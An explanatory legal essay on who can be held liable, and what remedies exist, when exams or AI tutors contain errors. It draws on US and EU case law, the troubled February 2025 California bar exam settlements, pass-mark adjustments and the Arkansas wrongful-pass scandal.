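A candidate who pays a private testing organisation has a contract with it and can argue that it promised to score the exam correctly. The organisation's terms often limit the remedy to a refund, a new score or a free retake. Courts will make a test maker keep its promises, but they seldom decide the score themselves. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court found that ETS, a large American test maker, had not considered in good faith a student's evidence that he had sat the test himself. The court ordered ETS to consider the evidence but did not order it to release the score.

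The contract claim is weaker against a vendor. California candidates sued Meazure, which delivered the February 2025 bar exam. *Online Test Proctor Fights Suit Over California Bar Exam* (Keckley, 2025) reports Meazure's response that it had made no direct promises or sales to them. Meazure also argued that no contract existed because candidates paid their fees to the State Bar, according to the law firm Sauder Schelkopf (2025). ACS, which drafted questions with ChatGPT, could make the same arguments.

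A candidate can sue for negligence, or carelessness that causes harm, without having a contract. But courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, such as a delayed salary, when the two sides had no dealings with each other. The candidate must also prove that the error changed the result. For example, someone who scored 66 on an exam with a pass mark of 70 would still have failed if the answer key had been wrong for only one one-point question.

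Public licensing bodies can also claim immunity from damages. In *Kohn v. State Bar of California* (2023), a case about disability accommodations on the bar exam, a federal appeals court held that the State Bar is an arm of the state, which generally protects it from claims for damages in federal court. California's Government Code also shields public bodies from liability for granting or refusing a licence when the decision involves discretion. A candidate could argue that applying an answer key involves no discretion, but a court might disagree. Immunity from damages doesn't rule out every remedy. For example, a candidate who is refused admission to the bar can ask the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

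Courts that do hear such cases tend to defer to examiners. In *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), a federal appeals court held that Georgia did not have to review failed bar exams because candidates could sit them again. New York's courts have been less deferential about civil service exams. Under *Acosta v. Lang* (1963), a candidate can win by showing that their answer was at least as good as the official one. The nursing candidate who chose "headache" in the warfarin question would have a reasonable case under that rule.

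Using language models to grade students may weaken a school's argument for judicial deference. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), about a student dismissed after failing a national medical exam, the US Supreme Court said that judges should override such decisions only if those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A school that accepted a model's essay scores without reading the essays would be vulnerable to that criticism, but one whose examiners had read them could probably still rely on deference, even if the examiners were wrong.

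### The Praxis settlement

The best precedent for a mass scoring error predates language models. ETS ran the Praxis exams, which many American states require of new teachers. In 2003 and early 2004, its graders marked short written answers on one of these exams too strictly. About 27,000 people received scores that were too low, and ETS wrongly told about 4,100 of them that they had failed. Candidates began suing in 2004, and in 2006 ETS agreed to pay $11.1 million, or about $2,700 for each person wrongly failed, before lawyers' fees.

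These candidates had advantages that most others lack. They had paid ETS, a private company, directly, and it had admitted the error and knew whose results had changed. A case over a model that marked essays too strictly would be very similar, but candidates given a badly drafted question might never learn that it was flawed. The Praxis case ended in a settlement, so it is better evidence of what a test maker will pay than of what the law requires.

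Access to the questions can matter as much as the law. In Minnesota in 2000, a lawyer whose daughter had failed a maths test required for graduation got to see the test and found errors in the answer key. About 8,000 students had wrongly failed. The scoring company later agreed to pay up to $7 million. Few licensing candidates could check their exams this way, because boards keep their questions secret.

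### What a trainee must prove

American courts have mostly refused to hear claims that a school taught badly, known as "educational malpractice". In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a high school graduate who could barely read sued his school district. The California court rejected the claim because it saw no workable standard for good teaching and too many other reasons why a pupil might not learn.

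Courts have shown the same reluctance when doctors sue over their training. In *Swidryk v. Saint Michael's Medical Center* (1985), a patient's family sued a first-year resident over a birth. The resident then sued the hospital's director of medical education for poor training and supervision, but a New Jersey court dismissed the resident's claim. A resident who blamed an AI tutor for a wrong dose would probably meet the same objection.

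A student can enforce a school's specific promise more easily than a general claim to a good education. In *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), a college basketball player sued after leaving university with very weak reading skills. A federal appeals court rejected his claim about the quality of his education but let him argue that the university had failed to provide tutoring it had promised. A medical school could face a similar claim if it advertised that a pharmacist had checked all of its language-model tutor's dosing answers but never arranged the checks. Unfortunately, this liability also gives schools a reason to promise less.

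The objection about standards is less convincing when a trainee is taught a wrong dose than when a student is left reading poorly. A court can see that a tutor contradicted the drug's label without deciding what good teaching is. It might still doubt causation, since the trainee had other teachers and a duty to look the dose up. English courts have been somewhat more open to negligent teaching claims, although they too avoid second-guessing academic judgement.

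### What a patient must prove

A patient's claim against the practitioner is the most straightforward. The patient has to show that the treatment fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and caused an injury. It hardly matters where the practitioner learned the mistake, and having learned it from the tutor is no defence. The hospital is usually liable for its employees too, so an injured patient may get full compensation even if no one raises the language model's role.

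A claim against the school is much harder to win. In *Moore v. Vanderloo* (1986), a woman who had a stroke after a chiropractor manipulated her neck sued the chiropractor's college for failing to teach the risk. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected her claim as one for educational malpractice, even though she was a patient, not a student.

Even a court that accepted the claim would require proof that the lesson caused the injury. Suppose residents who never used the tutor make a certain dosing error in 4 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and residents who saw the tutor's wrong answer make it in 6. If nothing else differs between the groups, the chance that the tutor caused a particular error in the second group is (6 − 4)/6, or 33%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the second group's error rate would have to exceed 8 in 1,000, double the first group's.

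A saved conversation would be better evidence than these rates, especially if the resident testified to relying on it. The logs that let a school warn its former students could also help a patient sue the school. A school may be tempted to delete them early, so accreditors have good reason to set a minimum period for keeping them.

Suing the licensing body looks harder still. The California immunity for refusing a licence also covers granting one. The patient would also have to prove that the practitioner passed only because of a flawed question, and that a better-qualified person would have avoided the injury. Courts can be sceptical about that second step. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that treating a patient without a licence was not in itself evidence of negligence, though the legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice.

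### Is flawed content a defective product?

Product liability attracts claimants because it is often strict, meaning they need only prove that a defective product injured them. Two decisions of the same American appeals court show how much these claims depend on what counts as a "product".

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate a poisonous species. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court worried that a wider rule would discourage people from publishing.

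In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the court upheld liability for a chart of the approach to Las Vegas airport after a plane crashed. The chart's figures were correct, but it showed two views of the approach at very different scales, which could mislead a pilot. The *Winter* court distinguished the cases by comparing the chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use rather than read. It added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product.

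A medical textbook falls on the same side of this line as the mushroom guide. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by following a treatment in a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. An AI tutor that explains how anticoagulants work resembles the textbook. A tool that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function is closer to the flight chart, because the user is supposed to act on the result. Many AI tutors will both explain drugs and calculate doses in the same conversation.

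Product liability law is a poor fit for exam questions. Candidates don't rely on a question for their safety, and their loss is usually financial, which American product liability law generally leaves to contract law.

### Recent rulings on chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida made a different distinction, between claims about a chatbot app's design and claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A mother had sued the company behind the app after her teenage son's suicide, and the judge allowed product liability claims about the design to go ahead. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the distinction. A patient's lawyer would presumably follow it by attacking the tutor's design, such as its failure to look up doses in an approved source, more than the wrong sentence itself.

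In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after a journalist received a false claim from ChatGPT that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A medical student told to use an AI tutor for a course has more reason to believe its output, so the court's reasoning may not apply as well to that student.

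An organisation has a weaker defence when the chatbot is on its own website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares for bereaved travellers, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help a candidate who missed an exam because a certifying body's chatbot gave the wrong date.

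### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured patient can claim without having bought or used the software, and the manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced if someone else, such as a supervising doctor, also made a mistake.

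Under the Directive, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. These rules might help a claimant prove that a model gave a wrong dose because of a fault in the tutor. They would help less in proving that the lesson led to a prescription written months later, because that link depends on human memory.

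It is uncertain whether a wrong answer makes the software defective. Under the Directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A tutor seems different because it generates its advice, which is arguably the job it was built to do. But the vendor of a tutor that merely repeated an error in an uploaded textbook could reasonably rely on *Krone*.

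Failed candidates gain very little from the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so national contract and negligence law still govern claims for a lost year of salary.

### Who paid in California

Money has changed hands over the February 2025 bar exam, mostly because of the failures in delivering it.

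| Who pays | Who benefits | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meazure | State Bar | $5.25 million, plus a waived invoice of $1.36 million | Settlement of the State Bar's lawsuit |
| Meazure | Test takers | $1.35 million (proposed) | Settlement of a class action |
| State Bar | Applicants who withdrew | About $2 million | Refunds, including some for illness and wildfires |
| State Bar | People who failed or withdrew | $2.1 million used by March 2026, and $1.2 million unused | Fee waivers for later exams |

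The State Bar of California sued Meazure in May 2025 for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, seeking compensatory and punitive damages. They settled in July 2026, a few days after the state audit. Neither admitted wrongdoing, according to ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*. The settlement's cash payment is close to what the refunds and waivers could cost, and the State Bar said it would help offset those costs.

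Under the State Bar of California's *General Release and Settlement Agreement*, the State Bar may not help anyone else pursue a related claim against Meazure, except where the law, a court order or an audit requires it. The State Bar has the best documents, but it therefore cannot volunteer them to candidates with such claims. A judge had already refused to let a test taker join the State Bar's lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar lawsuit over troubled February 2025 bar exam may proceed* (2026).

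Candidates had filed their own suits in federal court, the first within days of the exam. *Meazure Facing Class Action Lawsuit Over Online Testing Platform Malfunctions* lists claims under California's laws on unfair competition, consumer remedies and product warranties. Meazure argued that consumer laws didn't cover its software because it was an "intangible item", much as publishers argue that ideas are not products. The judge paused the case for mediation, and seven plaintiffs reached a preliminary settlement in August 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law Grads Settle Class Action Related to California Bar Exam*.

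That agreement would also require Meazure to complete quality checks before it proctors future bar exams, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*. The plaintiffs have asked for preliminary approval, but there appears to be no public report that the judge has granted it. Split equally among about 4,200 test takers, $1.35 million would be roughly $320 each, before lawyers' fees. Praxis candidates nominally did much better, but ETS had conceded that all 4,100 of them had passed.

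None of these lawsuits seems to have been about the questions ChatGPT drafted, and no public claim over them is known. A candidate would have had to show that the seven flagged AI-drafted questions that still counted toward the score had caused them to fail, and the court had since lowered the exam's pass mark. The State Bar could in principle still sue ACS, because its settlement released only Meazure and people connected with it, but ACS's contract was so vague that it left little to enforce.

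### Correcting a flawed question

Most candidates would prefer a correct result to a small payment. If a question is flawed, the certifying body can accept another answer, give every candidate the mark or drop the question, and the choice affects who passes.

In a hypothetical exam of 100 questions with a pass mark of 70%, three candidates chose different answers to the warfarin question, and each answered 69 of the other 99 questions correctly.

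| Scoring rule | Chose "stools" | Chose "headache" | Chose a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 70/100, pass | 69/100, fail | 69/100, fail |
| Accept both defensible answers | 70/100, pass | 70/100, pass | 69/100, fail |
| Give everyone the mark | 70/100, pass | 70/100, pass | 70/100, pass |
| Drop the question | 69/99, fail | 69/99, fail | 69/99, fail |

Accepting both answers is the fairest choice here because it corrects the error without rewarding a mistake. Dropping the question can take a pass away from someone who gave a good answer, unless the board also adjusts the pass mark. Dropping makes more sense when no answer is defensible or the question tests nothing useful. California dropped its 29 questions before releasing results, so no candidate had a reported pass changed to a fail.

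Boards that find an error after releasing results often correct only the scores that were too low. When a scanning problem affected the SAT college entrance test in October 2005, the College Board raised about 4,400 such scores but did not lower about 600 that were too high. This is generous to students and probably harmless for college admissions. It is harder to defend for a licence, because the people who might be harmed by a wrongful pass have no say.

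A retake is a poor substitute for a correct score. A candidate whose ability is exactly at the pass mark has only about an even chance of passing the retake, and may have to study for months first. A retake is the right remedy when there is nothing to rescore. The California State Auditor reports that 78 people sat full or partial makeup exams. The makeup exams were for candidates who could not start the original exam, or had submitted fewer than four of the six written answers or fewer than 100 of the 200 multiple-choice answers.

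A refund helps even less when someone needs a licence. After technical problems stopped the July 2026 bar exam in Tacoma, Washington, the state bar association refunded more than $160,000 to 154 candidates (Hill, 2026, *Bar candidates impacted by Washington exam cancellation receive refunds*). The refunds averaged a little over $1,000, which doesn't replace a lawyer's salary for the months until the next exam.

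### Lowering the pass mark

California's largest remedy was to make the exam easier to pass. The State Auditor traces the rise in the pass rate, from an estimated 36% to 65.3%, to four changes:

- A lower pass mark, together with estimated scores for unanswered questions, added about 22 percentage points.
- Using the higher of two graders' scores on written answers, instead of the average, added 5.4 points, or 227 people.
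- Replacing a candidate's score on the practical task with their essay score, where the essay score was higher, added 1.9 points, or 80 people.

The crashes and poor administration, not the AI-drafted questions, led to all of this. ACS had suggested a pass mark based on past candidates' results, and the Committee of Bar Examiners chose a lower one because of the difficulties candidates had reported.

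A simplified example shows what lowering a pass mark does. Suppose 1,000 candidates deserve scores from 60 to 79, with 50 candidates at each score, and the proper pass mark is 70. Software failures reduce the scores of 40% of the candidates by five marks each.

| Pass mark | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 69 | 80 | 30 |
| 68 | 60 | 60 |
| 67 | 40 | 90 |
| 66 | 20 | 120 |
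| 65 | 0 | 150 |

With a pass mark of 70, the candidates wrongly failed are those who deserved 70 to 74 but lost five marks to software failures. Each point taken off the pass mark lets 20 of them pass, but it also passes 30 candidates who had no software problems and deserved to fail. Lowering the mark is worthwhile only if a wrongful failure is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful pass. If the software failures had affected only 10% of candidates, there would be nine wrongful passes for each wrongful failure corrected.

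Adding five marks only for the candidates who lost them would avoid both errors, but it requires knowing how many marks each candidate lost. Crash logs can't show how much a distracted candidate would have written. California partly did this by estimating scores for missing answers, which affected about 9% of test takers on the multiple-choice section. Taking the higher of two graders' scores was much less precise. If the two marks vary independently around the deserved mark with a standard deviation of 5, the higher one will exceed the deserved mark by about 2.8 on average (5/√π), whether or not the candidate's computer crashed.

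Together the changes produced about 1,240 extra passes. Some of these candidates would have passed on a working platform, but nobody can say how many. The pass mark behind the 36% estimate came from past results, so the fact that the estimate looks normal for a February exam doesn't prove that the crashes did little harm. Still, the final rate was almost double that of the previous four February exams. Unless this group was unusually strong, many of the extra passes probably went to people who would have failed an ordinary exam.

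The court had reasons to accept that. The State Bar, not the candidates, had caused the problem, and a second exam could not have given back the months the candidates had lost. But some of the burden of the remedy fell on clients, who had no part in the negotiations.

### Wrongful passes in Arkansas

On December 7, 2026, the Arkansas Supreme Court ordered the suspension of the licences of lawyers who had failed the bar exam but been reported as passing, according to NEA Report's *Chief Justice’s Son Among 82 Wrongly Given Passing Scores* (2026). A review had found 82 such people across six exams between July 2020 and July 2024.

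Prosecutors accuse the official who ran the court's exam office of changing answers and scores, and she has pleaded not guilty to 65 felony charges. The case did not involve AI or bad questions. The justice who supervised the office is now chief justice, and her son is among the 82 candidates. She took no part in the ruling, and investigators have found no evidence that any of the candidates knew about the alleged changes. The court acknowledged its "institutional responsibility" for the office.

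Investigators relied on records to establish what had happened. For the July 2020 exam, they compared a photograph of one candidate's answer sheet with the sheet sent for grading and found four changed answers. For later exams, they found spreadsheets listing both the essay scores examiners gave and the scores the office reported. NCBE recalculated the results from recovered records and found that some people recorded as passing had scored between 240 and 269, below the pass mark of 270. About 11,400 files disappeared from the office's system in January 2026, and records for some other exams are still missing, so the total could rise.

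The suspensions begin on January 15, 2027. Hill (2026) reports in *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar* that lawyers can contest them, and that the state must then prove they did not earn a passing score. Otherwise they must retake and pass the exam. ABC News' *Arkansas will suspend attorneys whose bar exam scores were manipulated in scandal* (2026) reports that in the meantime they can practise provisionally, mainly under a licensed lawyer's supervision, until the end of April 2028. This seems a sensible compromise for people who did nothing wrong and may have practised competently for six years. Supervision protects clients better than leaving the licences alone, and it harms the lawyers less than an immediate ban.

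In Arkansas, the lawyers must also notify all their current and former clients, and the court has begun reviewing the cases they handled. California could not do this for its extra passes, because those lawyers met the standard its court had set. A board that discovered a scoring model had passed the wrong people could take the same steps, but only if it had kept the candidates' answers and original scores. Arkansas required its exam office to keep such records for 25 years.
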